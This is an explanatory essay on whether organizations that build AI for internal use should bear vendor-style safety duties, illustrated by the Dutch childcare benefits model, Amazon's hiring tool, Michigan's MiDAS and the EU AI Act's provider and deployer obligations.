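# Should Organizations That Build AI for Their Own Use Carry the Safety Duties of Vendors?

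## Building AI for your own use, and what sellers of AI owe

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) for sensitive work, such as screening job applicants or detecting disease, increasingly have legal duties to test it, document it and report its failures. A hospital, bank or employer that builds a similar system for its own use may have all, some or none of these duties, depending on the country and on what the system does. Legislators wrote much of safety law with goods for sale in mind, and people disagree about how far it should apply to organizations that don't sell the AI they build.

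Many organizations build AI for their own use. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of those inventories by the think tank Brookings, counts more than 3,600 uses for 2025. Most entries omit who built the system. Of the roughly 1,600 that include it, contractors built or helped build about 63%, and agencies built the rest, more than a third, entirely themselves. Among systems in full operation, the share built entirely in-house is lower, at 28%. An earlier tally by the CIO Council, a body of federal technology chiefs, put in-house development at about half. Businesses also build their own AI. At the consulting firm McKinsey, 75% of 40,000 employees use the firm's own AI platform every month, according to an article from Case Western Reserve University.

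Firms choose between building and buying AI for fairly ordinary economic reasons. They tend to buy standard inputs and make unusual or fast-changing ones themselves, because a workable contract for the latter is hard to write (Fortune, 2026). AI coding tools have also made building cheaper. But *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*, a 2026 commentary from the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, points out that software buyers are also paying for compliance work and a vendor they can sue.

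### Who is who

An own-use builder is an organization that develops or adapts an AI system and uses it without supplying it to others. A vendor sells, licenses or otherwise supplies a system to others.

Legal texts use different categories. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. US state laws use "developer" for anyone who builds or substantially modifies a system. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. An organization can be both maker and deployer of the same system, and one that builds for its own use normally is. It can also have different roles for different systems, so *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a compliance guide for organizations outside the EU, has them determine their role separately for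 each system, based on its purpose, its actual use, the people it affects and any changes they have made to it.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data to adapt it to a task, makes it harder to separate buying AI from building it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four US health systems that had bought a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each had the tool fine-tuned on data from its own past patients before switching it on, so each customer ran a model that existed nowhere else.

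In an external review, someone independent of the organization that built and uses a system examines that system. The review can be as light as an outside researcher trying out a public product for a few days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a much deeper kind, in which qualified outside auditors would check the leading AI companies' claims against their non-public records and systems.

### An employer with 10,000 applications

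Take an employer that receives 10,000 job applications a year. Software ranks them, and recruiters read the top 500. The employer can get its ranking in one of these ways:

- (A) It buys a finished tool from a vendor.
- (B) It downloads an open-weight model, one whose maker has published the trained parameters for anyone to run and alter, and fine-tunes it on past applications.
- (C) It trains a model of its own from scratch.

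Whether the employer built or bought the tool makes very little difference to the applicant. She did not pick the tool, cannot inspect it, and probably does not know which kind it is. She sees only an invitation or a rejection. If a fault denies one applicant in a hundred a reading they deserved, 100 people a year lose their chance, whether a vendor's engineers or the employer's made the mistake.

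A bought tool can be worse for her in one way, because a vendor may supply the same ranking tool to dozens of employers. If it misjudges an applicant, it can repeat the mistake at each of them, whereas a fault in an employer's own model affects only applicants to that employer.

### The duties of a vendor

Laws differ in which duties they impose and on which systems. The usual vendor-level duties are these, each with the kind of failure it is there to catch:

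- Risk management: the maker works through the ways the system could hurt someone and deals with them. This catches foreseeable dangers that nobody had the job of foreseeing.
- Testing: the maker measures how often the system errs, and for whom. This catches faults that do not show in the design, such as a ranking that works worse for older applicants.
- Documentation: the maker records the data, design and test results. This catches gaps in the work, and lets an investigator trace a fault later.
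- Assessment before use: the maker or an outside body checks the system against the legal requirements. This catches a system that is going live because of a deadline.
- Registration: the maker enters the system in an official list. This catches systems that the authorities would otherwise not know about.
- Monitoring: the maker keeps measuring after launch. This catches decay, for instance when the applicants change and the model does not.
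- Incident reporting: the maker tells an authority about serious failures. This catches patterns that no single organization can see.
- Recall: the maker withdraws or repairs the system. This catches the faulty copies still running elsewhere.

### Why product safety law starts at the sale

The OECD's *Analytical Report on Consumer Product Safety* (2009) gives the standard economic reason for regulating products. Markets work well when buyers can judge what they are buying. Anyone can see that a chainsaw is dangerous, but hardly any buyer can tell whether a particular one has a badly designed part, and the maker is far better placed to know. If buyers cannot tell a careful maker from a careless one, they will pay both the same price, even though the careful maker has higher costs.

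The OECD found that the EU, Japan, the United States and other jurisdictions allow businesses to place only safe products on the market, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. Sale is a sensible point at which to check safety because it is the last moment when the party that understands the product still has it. The OECD report also warns that heavy rules can reduce competition and slow innovation.

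A defective product can also injure people who did not buy it, as happened in *Codling v Paglia*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1973. A four-month-old Chrysler drifted across the centre line and struck the Codlings' car head-on. The jury found that the car was not fit for its purpose but that Chrysler had not been negligent. The court still held Chrysler liable to the Codlings, reasoning that often only the manufacturer can know whether a complicated product is safe. The car's owner was in a poor position to detect a steering defect, and the people in the oncoming car were in a worse one, since they had chosen neither the car nor its maker.

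In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court argued that if the law treats buyers and bystanders differently, it should give bystanders more protection, because buyers can at least inspect the goods and stick to reputable makers and shops, which bystanders ordinarily can't do.

These rulings concern who pays after an injury. They created no duty to test or register anything beforehand, and the rule in the California case covers an article that a manufacturer "places on the market", which excludes a builder who never sells. But the rulings separate two reasons for holding a seller responsible that usually occur together in a sale. The first is that the buyer cannot see what the seller knows. The second is that third parties can neither see it nor avoid the risk, which is true whether or not there was a sale.

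A job applicant is much closer to the driver in the oncoming lane than to the person who bought the Chrysler. She is not quite a bystander, though, because she chose to apply and stands to lose a job rather than her physical safety.

### When the maker is also the user

The buyer's ignorance is a problem in AI, and building in-house mostly removes it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that vendors control, describes public-sector purchasers who lack the capacity to evaluate what they buy, and vendors who invoke trade secrets when asked for information. An employer that trains its own model (C) can inspect all the training data. Fine-tuning a model (B) solves the problem only partly, because publishers of open-weight models often don't release the original training data. And in a large company, the recruiters may know no more about the data team's model than they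 would about a vendor's.

An employer that builds its own hiring AI also has reasons to be careful, because it suffers from bad hires and has no vendor to blame. But those reasons cover only part of the harm. The employer learns how the people it hired turned out, but never how a good candidate it ranked 4,000th would have done. Wrongly rejecting good applicants is the error that hurts applicants most, yet it does the employer little harm and is hard for the employer to notice.

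Customers do a fair amount of unpaid safety work by checking their suppliers, but an organization that builds AI for its own use has no customer for that AI. *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained*, a guide from the American standards institute ANSI, distinguishes first-party audits, in which an organization checks itself, from second-party audits by a customer and third-party audits by an independent body. An own-use builder gets no second-party audit, so it has only its own checks unless somebody orders an independent one.

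The sepsis tool illustrates how customers can check a vendor's product. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version, which Epic Systems released in 2018, and several health systems tested it on their own patients and found that it performed poorly. Epic issued a revised version in 2022. Wong and colleagues then compared the two across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They measured the probability that each version ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 depending on the site, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. This does not prove that the hospitals' tests led to the revision, but it does show several customers measuring the same product and publishing their findings, which cannot happen with a model that only one hospital has. Customer testing is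 still a limited safeguard. Health systems commonly install such tools without checking them locally, according to the same study, and in August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still running the old version.

Selling a product also lets outsiders test it. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru could test face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on a varied set of faces because those companies sold it commercially. They found gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that IBM later released more diverse training data and improved its algorithms. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that a regulator can learn about a released system from user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny, without asking its maker. A system that a company uses only internally produces none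 of these. That paper is about AI companies that run their most capable models in-house, and the point applies less strictly to an employer that ranks job applicants with its own system, because rejected applicants are outsiders who can complain. But each applicant knows only her own result, and someone would have to compare thousands of results to detect a skewed ranking.

So much depends on the builder's self-assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing*, again discussing AI companies, identifies two weaknesses in self-assessment. People inside an organization come to share its blind spots, and those who judge whether a system is ready work for those who want it launched. Both weaknesses can also arise when an organization builds AI only for its own use.

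There are also reasons for giving organizations that build AI for their own use lighter duties than vendors. A builder with a single copy of a system can recall it by switching it off, and the system's faults do not spread to other organizations. Unlike a vendor, the builder has no customers over whom to spread the cost of compliance, which affects how much the law can reasonably require of it.

### Three events that can trigger a duty

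The main events that legislators can use to trigger a duty are the sale of a system, its first use, and its effect on other people.

| Trigger | (A) Bought tool | (B) Fine-tuned open-weight model | (C) Model trained in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or other supply | Binds the vendor | Binds at most the publisher of the original model | Binds nobody |
| First use | Binds the vendor or the employer, depending on the rule | Binds the employer | Binds the employer |
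| Effect on other people | Binds the employer | Binds the employer | Binds the employer |

A sale is easy to identify because there is a contract and a date. Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules adopted from product regulation the idea that duties begin when a product enters the market, along with its other assumptions, including that makers finish a product before releasing it.

If safety duties begin at first use, they also cover organizations that build AI but don't sell it. The EU AI Act partly takes this approach, since its term "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use. But the date of first use can be hard to identify. Suppose an employer's data team spends a month testing a model that ranks job applications, while recruiters work as usual. The recruiters start glancing at the ranking, and by autumn they have stopped opening the lowest-ranked applications. No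 one ever launched the model, and the team may have retrained it several times along the way.

Safety duties can depend on how an AI system affects people, regardless of who built it. US federal agencies work under such a rule. They had until spring 2026 to apply minimum risk practices to their "high-impact" AI uses or stop them, whether they had bought the system or built it. The difficulty then is deciding which uses are high-impact. A use qualifies if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies make that call themselves. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classed as risky in 2024 and downgraded in 2025. For more than half of them, the agencies' reason was that the AI was not the principal basis. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter calls the test "extremely narrow".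 Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine.

The employer's ranking shows how much the wording matters. Recruiters choose whom to interview from the 500 applications they read, so the employer can say that people make its hiring decisions. But it excluded the other 9,500 applicants based on the ranking alone.

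## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and other tools their users built

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency used a model built by its own staff to decide whose claims to check. The agency, then part of the tax authority, helps families pay for rent and childcare. Every month the model scored new applications and requests for changes to both benefits, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones before paying out. The agency was an own-use builder because it never supplied the model to anyone else.

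In roughly the same years, the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021. The authority's model caused a fairly small part of the harm, although people often cite the scandal as a disaster caused by an algorithm.

### How the model picked people

The fullest public description of the model is in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament. Agency staff gave the model thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, along with a set of indicators. For childcare benefit, these included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the type of care, and the distance between home and carer. The software calculated which indicators were associated with errors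 and weighted them accordingly. For example, officials had found more mistakes among parents who paid only a small contribution themselves, so a small contribution added a lot to the score.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dual nationals counted as Dutch. Staff included it because a criminal gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, claimed benefits in their names and kept the money. Staff also had the impression that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more errors. Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score, but never by enough to get someone selected on that ground alone.

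The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. In principle, officials checked every application above 0.8 and then worked down the list, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. How far down they got depended on how many staff were available that month.

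The officials saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong. Meanwhile a new applicant got no money, sometimes for months. Someone already receiving the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. If the documents did not arrive, or the agency failed to file them properly, the official could wrongly cut the benefit.

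The results of these checks then became new training examples, which created a problem that the ministry's letter does not discuss at length. Until the end of 2019, officials applied the rules very strictly and could stop a childcare benefit because some information was missing. Such a case would presumably have been added to the training data as another incorrect application, so the model was partly learning to predict whom strict officials would penalize. The agency also trained it on some randomly selected applications, which would have weakened this effect.

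### Who had examined it

Hardly any outsider examined the model in its early years except the deputy national ombudsman, who questioned the nationality indicator in 2013. After hearing the agency's explanation, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Checking whether they were would have required looking at whom the model selected. The agency evaluated the model's technical performance and how much money the checks brought in, but according to the ministry, it did not properly consider the output as a whole until late 2019.

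The data protection authority began investigating after a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told it that nationality was not used to select childcare applicants for extra checks. In April 2019, the agency's director conceded the tax authority's earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete. Aleid Wolfsen, the data protection authority's chair, said the tax authority had put investigators on the wrong track several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

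In its 2020 report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful because the tax authority could have reached its aim in a less intrusive way. The regulator also found this use discriminatory because the difference in treatment was out of proportion to that aim, and later fined the finance minister. The tax authority said the indicator dated from 2013, but the regulator could confirm its use only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the earlier rounds of training.

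More problems emerged after the agency had abandoned the model. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) compared about 79,000 people whom officials had checked with everyone who received the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked. The ministry also found a second indicator linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which, according to the agency's own paperwork, was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Staff had also passed risk scores to fraud teams and to an inquiry into terrorist financing, although the ministry had told parliament four months earlier that the scores had not been used in one of these ways, in investigations of organized benefit fraud.

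Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described the tax authority's use of the model as racial profiling, and found that the authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before it started using the model.

Several vendor duties would probably have caught this. The most useful is testing, provided it covers whom the system selects as well as how often it is right. The comparison the ministry published in 2022 needed only the agency's own records, and staff could have made it in 2014. A duty to document each training round would have made the investigators' work much easier. If the agency had been required to register the model, parliament would at least have known that it existed.

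An assessment before use might also have caught the nationality indicator, but the record gives less reason to expect it. The deputy ombudsman saw the indicator, asked about it, and let it pass with a warning. The agency also already had a similar duty under EU data protection law, which required it to describe the model's privacy risks and how it would limit them. In July 2020, two years after the law began to apply, the agency's managers shut the model down for good because that description was inadequate. They adopted a proper assessment in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown.

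### How much of the harm came from the model

In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency reported what happened to people after the model selected them. Over the years the model had selected nearly 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people. About 26,000 were for childcare benefit and the rest for housing benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases.

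About 5,500 of the people the model selected had also been officially recognized as victims of the childcare benefits scandal. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports 43,753 recognized parents by the end of 2025, with an average award of about €40,400. These figures imply that the model selected about one in eight victims. The actual share is probably somewhat higher, because the count of 5,500 is roughly two years older than the total, but it is still a clear minority.

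Recognition is also a rough measure of harm. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) rejects this as incorrect and incomplete, and argues that nobody can tell from old mailing records who was wronged. The letter also lists what assessors look for when deciding whether the agency was biased against a parent, such as whether officials stopped the benefit without assessing the case individually, demanded too many documents, or refused the benefit over the slightest irregularity. The list covers only how officials handled a case, not how it reached them.

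The rules caused most of what these parents went through. A family could lose the benefit over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, and the tax authority then demanded large sums back, immediately and in one payment. Amnesty International describes debt, lost jobs, evictions and broken marriages. It also reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection, which rewarded officials for reclaiming money whether or not the accusation was right.

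The agency's study tried to separate the model from the handling. It drew 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 that officials had checked for other reasons. For childcare benefit, the second group consisted of people receiving large amounts, whom the agency regarded as risky for that reason alone. The two childcare groups fared much the same:

| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
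|---|---|---|
| Later recognized as victims (leaving out a group chosen because they were victims) | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |
| Got a reminder after failing to answer fully | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Marked for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

The row on reminders is the most informative. The law required the agency to send a reminder and wait before stopping a benefit. The agency mostly failed to do this, and failed more often for people the model had not selected. The last row is evidence against the model, though the extra checks it shows rarely led to a new demand for documents.

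The study has some weaknesses. Agency staff carried it out, though two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for housing benefit proved unsuitable because officials had often recently checked the same people. Even the childcare comparison is not wholly independent of the model, because the agency had also used the model's prepared data to select large benefits. The finding that two groups got equally harsh treatment also does not show whether either deserved it or who ended up in each group.

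The discrimination lies in who ended up in each group, and selection by people was at least as discriminatory as selection by the software. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that in 2014 the odds of being selected by the model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for other people. For selection by the tax authority's CAF team, which pursued organized fraud mainly at childcare organizations, the odds ratio was 16.10. Employees chose the CAF team's targets, sometimes after looking up nationalities, and occasionally asked for the model's scores as well.

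*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, divides the blame similarly. It holds the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts responsible for laws that treated small mistakes as fraud and for leaving people without protection. It treats the use of data as one failure among several, and finds that risk-based checks violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment. Although Amnesty International's report is about the model, it calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

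The model helped determine which applicants faced a harsh system, and it selected poor, single and foreign applicants more often than others. Vendor-level duties could have prevented that disparity, but they would not have changed the rule that a small error could cost a family a large sum. With a perfectly fair model, a different set of families would have faced the same officials.

### France, Amazon and the Department of Veterans Affairs

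France's national family benefits fund also built its own scoring model. Since the early 2010s, the fund has scored recipients from 0 to 1 on the risk that it is overpaying them, and its staff check people with high scores. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions and published an analysis in 2023, more than ten years after the scoring began. In those versions, low income, unemployment and receiving income support all raised the score. In October 2024, 15 organizations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

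This fault is harder to catch than the Dutch one. People on income-dependent benefits have to declare their circumstances often, so they probably do make more errors, and the model could well have passed an accuracy test. The objection is that the fund concentrates its checks on the people least able to cope with them. A risk assessment that examined who bears the burden of the checks would have revealed this, and publishing the indicators would have let others raise it. Incident reporting would not have helped, because no individual check looks like an incident.

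Amazon itself found the fault in a hiring tool it had built. According to a 2018 Reuters report based on five people who knew the project, an Amazon team began building software in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on a decade of résumés, most of them from men. Within about a year, the team noticed that the software was marking down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers corrected for these terms but could not be sure the software would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

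Amazon caught this fault through testing that no AI law required, though it had reason to fear a discrimination suit. The case is probably the best evidence here for letting own-use builders check themselves. It also shows the limits of that approach, since rejected applicants learned of the problem only because insiders spoke to a reporter. Registration would have revealed the tool to outsiders, but an entry written in 2014 would not have mentioned a flaw the team had not yet found.

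The third tool was much cruder. In early 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a script to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings that June. The script passed the opening part of each contract, about 10,000 characters, to a general-purpose AI model, with instructions to label the contract "munchable" if the department could do without it. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts this way. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before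 cancelling them, and Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should run the code and simply follow its output.

Almost any test would have exposed this script's errors. Someone who knew the contracts could have compared 20 of the outputs with the real figures in an afternoon. Duties that take effect later, such as monitoring and recall, would have been of little use for a tool that a department runs once over a pile of documents. Building such a tool also takes little work now. One engineer with access to a bought model made this one in days, and a law that begins with a lengthy conformity assessment is designed for builders who work more deliberately.

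### A bought system with the same failings

Michigan's unemployment agency hired outside companies to build MiDAS, a system to detect fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. It went live in October 2013 and compared claims with employers' records. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the amount in dispute, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

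The state later reviewed the fraud findings up to August 2015, as Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. Of the 40,195 findings MiDAS made without human involvement, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which an employee played some part, 44% were wrong. That makes about 44,000 false findings of fraud in under two years. The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of a smaller batch of cases.

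MiDAS had the checks that own-use builders lack. Its vendors had reputations to protect and a contract to meet, and the agency that hired them could have refused to accept the work. These checks didn't prevent the harm, probably because the agency got what it wanted. The agency itself set the most damaging rules, including the ten-day limit and the decision to let the software find fraud on its own. A safety duty that applied only to vendors would not have covered those choices.

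The Dutch agency built its system and the Michigan agency bought one, but both treated a discrepancy or a missing reply as something close to guilt and demanded repayment before the person had a realistic chance to explain. If anything, the bought system was worse, because in the Netherlands an official made every decision. Two agencies are far too few to show that building in-house makes no difference in general, but they make it hard to argue that buying is a safeguard in itself.

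If the agency had tested MiDAS on old cases that employees had already decided, it would have caught the system's errors before launch. Monitoring would have caught them soon afterwards by showing that claimants were overturning an alarming share of the findings on appeal. Registration would have achieved nothing, because Michigan did not hide the system.

### Why these cases are not a sample

These five cases don't show how often tools built in-house go wrong. They became public because a source tipped off a regulator, insiders talked to reporters, a campaign group obtained some code, or claimants sued. Four of the five concern public bodies, which have to answer to parliaments and courts and respond to requests for documents. Welfare agencies get especially close attention. In November 2024 alone, Amnesty International criticized the Dutch student finance agency's risk profiling in *Profiled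 without protection* (2024) and, as Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reported, Denmark's fraud detection.

A private company can drop a faulty model without telling anyone, as Amazon evidently meant to do. Any count of failures leaves out these cases and those the builder never noticed, which may be the larger group. Successes are under-reported too, because the press doesn't cover hiring models that work. Both gaps also affect bought systems, but probably less, since a vendor's other customers may find the same fault and talk about it.

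### What US federal agencies must do

The minimum practices that US federal agencies owe for high-impact AI, built or bought, come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, issued in April 2025. For every such use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, under conditions close to those of its real use
- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the quality of the data and the likely effects on people, and have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it
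- keep monitoring the system for poor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it and make sure that they can intervene
- give people a way to appeal against decisions
- take account of feedback from users and the public

An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The yearly inventory of AI uses works as a kind of register.

These rules come fairly close to a vendor's duties, and they apply to whoever uses the system. The main omission is outside scrutiny, because the independent reviewer can work for the same organization. The Dutch agency's own evaluations give some idea of what such a reviewer might overlook. The rules do include an appeal, which vendors' duties don't usually include and which parents in the Netherlands and claimants in Michigan badly needed.

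They can cover many home-made systems, since more than a third of the inventory's uses with a named builder were built entirely in-house. But the "principal basis" test gives agencies a way to avoid them. The Department of Veterans Affairs could say that its staff, not the script, decided which contracts to cancel. The Dutch agency could have said the same of its model, which never decided an application.

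## The EU AI Act and systems built for own use

That argument is weaker under the EU AI Act. The Act exempts some software that plays only a minor part in a decision, but never software that profiles people, as both the Dutch model and the employer's ranking tool do. It also has no exemption for systems that nobody sells, so an organization that builds a high-risk system for its own use has almost the same duties as a vendor. For most such systems, those duties start only in December 2027.

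A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass an outside assessment under EU product law. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, justice, and elections. The European Commission's web overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so ranking job applications is a high-risk use whoever built the software.

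### Provider and deployer at once

Under the EU AI Act's definitions, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company can be the provider of a system that it uses only internally. A provider need not sell its system, because under Article 3(3) putting it into service is enough. Article 3(11) defines that as supplying a system for first use to a deployer "or for own use in the Union". Article 3(4), which defines a deployer, does not exclude an organization that made the system itself.

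The employer that trains its own model (C) therefore has both roles. When its recruiters first rank real applications with it, the employer puts it into service for its own use and so becomes its provider. It is also the deployer, because the recruiters work under its authority. (The rule is narrower for general-purpose AI models, where only placing on the market makes a company a provider.)

An organization that builds an AI tool for its own staff probably puts it into service "under its own name or trademark" even if the tool carries no name. Few organizations brand internal software, so if the phrase required branding, the words "for own use" would cover almost nothing. An employer's lawyer might still argue otherwise, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

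The definition also covers organizations that have a system built for them. Under EU law, Michigan's unemployment agency would probably have been the provider of MiDAS, if the system counted as AI.

An employer also cannot avoid these duties for long by calling a system a trial. Testing in real conditions counts as putting a system into service unless it meets the Act's conditions, which include a testing plan approved by the authorities and, generally, the consent of the people involved. If recruiters have come to rely on a test version, as in the earlier example, the employer has probably put the system into service without realizing it.

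### What the employer owes as provider

For a model it trained itself (C), the employer has these main duties:

- Risk management (Article 9): it must identify the foreseeable risks to applicants' health, safety and rights, reduce them, and test the model against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. It must keep doing this for as long as the model is in use.
- Data governance (Article 10): the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the employer must examine them for bias. Amazon's mostly male résumés would have struggled to pass.
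- Technical documentation (Article 11): before launch, the employer must write down how it designed, trained and tested the model. It must keep these records for ten years. The rule would have covered the early rounds of training that the Dutch agency left undocumented.
- Logging (Article 12): the system must record events automatically, so that someone can later trace how it behaved. The employer keeps the logs for at least six months.
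- Human oversight (Article 14): recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, overrule it and switch it off. An employer whose recruiters never open 9,500 of the 10,000 applications may find it hard to show that they oversee the ranking.
- Quality management (Article 17): the employer needs written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, and must name who is responsible for what.
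- Registration (Article 49): it must enter itself and the system in an EU database, most of which is public, with the system's purpose and a short description of its inputs and logic. An honest entry for the Dutch model might well have mentioned nationality.
- Monitoring (Article 72): it must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after launch.
- Incident reporting (Article 73): it must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

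The employer also has to make the system accurate and secure, and write instructions for its users, who in this case are its own recruiters.

To test a model for discrimination, a builder often needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, but data protection law restricts the use of this information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, allows providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias only if no other data would work. They must protect the data, share them with nobody and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, including employers that use a bought tool.

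The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, even if no one is injured. An employer that discovers its ranking system unlawfully disadvantages older applicants must therefore report this as a serious incident. The duty depends on someone discovering the problem, which takes testing or monitoring.

Read literally, however, Article 73 does not apply to an employer that never supplies its model to anyone. It covers providers of systems "placed on the Union market", and such an employer has not placed its model on any market. This probably matters little in practice, because the employer is also a deployer, and deployers must report serious incidents to the authorities too.

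### What it owes as deployer

If the employer buys the tool (A), the vendor has the duties listed above and the employer has only a deployer's duties. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool and keep its logs. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it uses such a tool on its existing staff, for instance to choose whom to promote, it must first inform them and their representatives.

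An employer that replaces the bought tool with its own model (C) keeps these duties and also takes on the vendor's. The applicant has much the same protection on paper in both cases.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A city council that uses software to rank job applicants must therefore do the assessment, while an ordinary company using the same software does not have to. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI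 Act* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticizes this limited scope and the lack of procedural safeguards.

The Dutch benefits agency would have had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, the duty that comes closest to making an agency consider who would bear the burden of its checks. But in similar cases a deployer may rely on an assessment the provider has already carried out, according to the text of Article 27 on Springlex (2024), an online edition of the Act. An agency that built its own system is also the provider, so it could rely on its own earlier assessment.

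The deployer must at least send the results to the authorities. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), deployers will have to use a standard template, which the Commission published in draft in November 2026 and is taking comments on until 15 January 2027.

### Who checks

The Act gives organizations that build AI for their own use the same duties as vendors, but for most listed uses it requires neither to get an external review. The provider carries out the conformity assessment itself by comparing its quality management, documentation and development process with the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration that the system conforms and adds the CE marking. The people who built the system may also assess it. The rules for US federal agencies, by contrast, require a reviewer who did not work on the system.

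A company that sells hiring software assesses itself in the same way, so the Act does not favour own-use builders on this point. But an employer's own model gets less scrutiny under the same duties because it has no customers to test it.

A provider that assesses itself would normally work from harmonised standards, technical specifications that turn the law's broad requirements into concrete steps. A system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are unfinished. For now, an employer has to work out largely for itself what counts as "sufficiently representative" data.

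Biometrics is the only listed use that may require an outside assessor. A provider of a system that identifies people remotely, categorises them by their physical features or infers their emotions may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. These rules also apply to own-use builders. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the product law requires, which may or may not involve an outside body.

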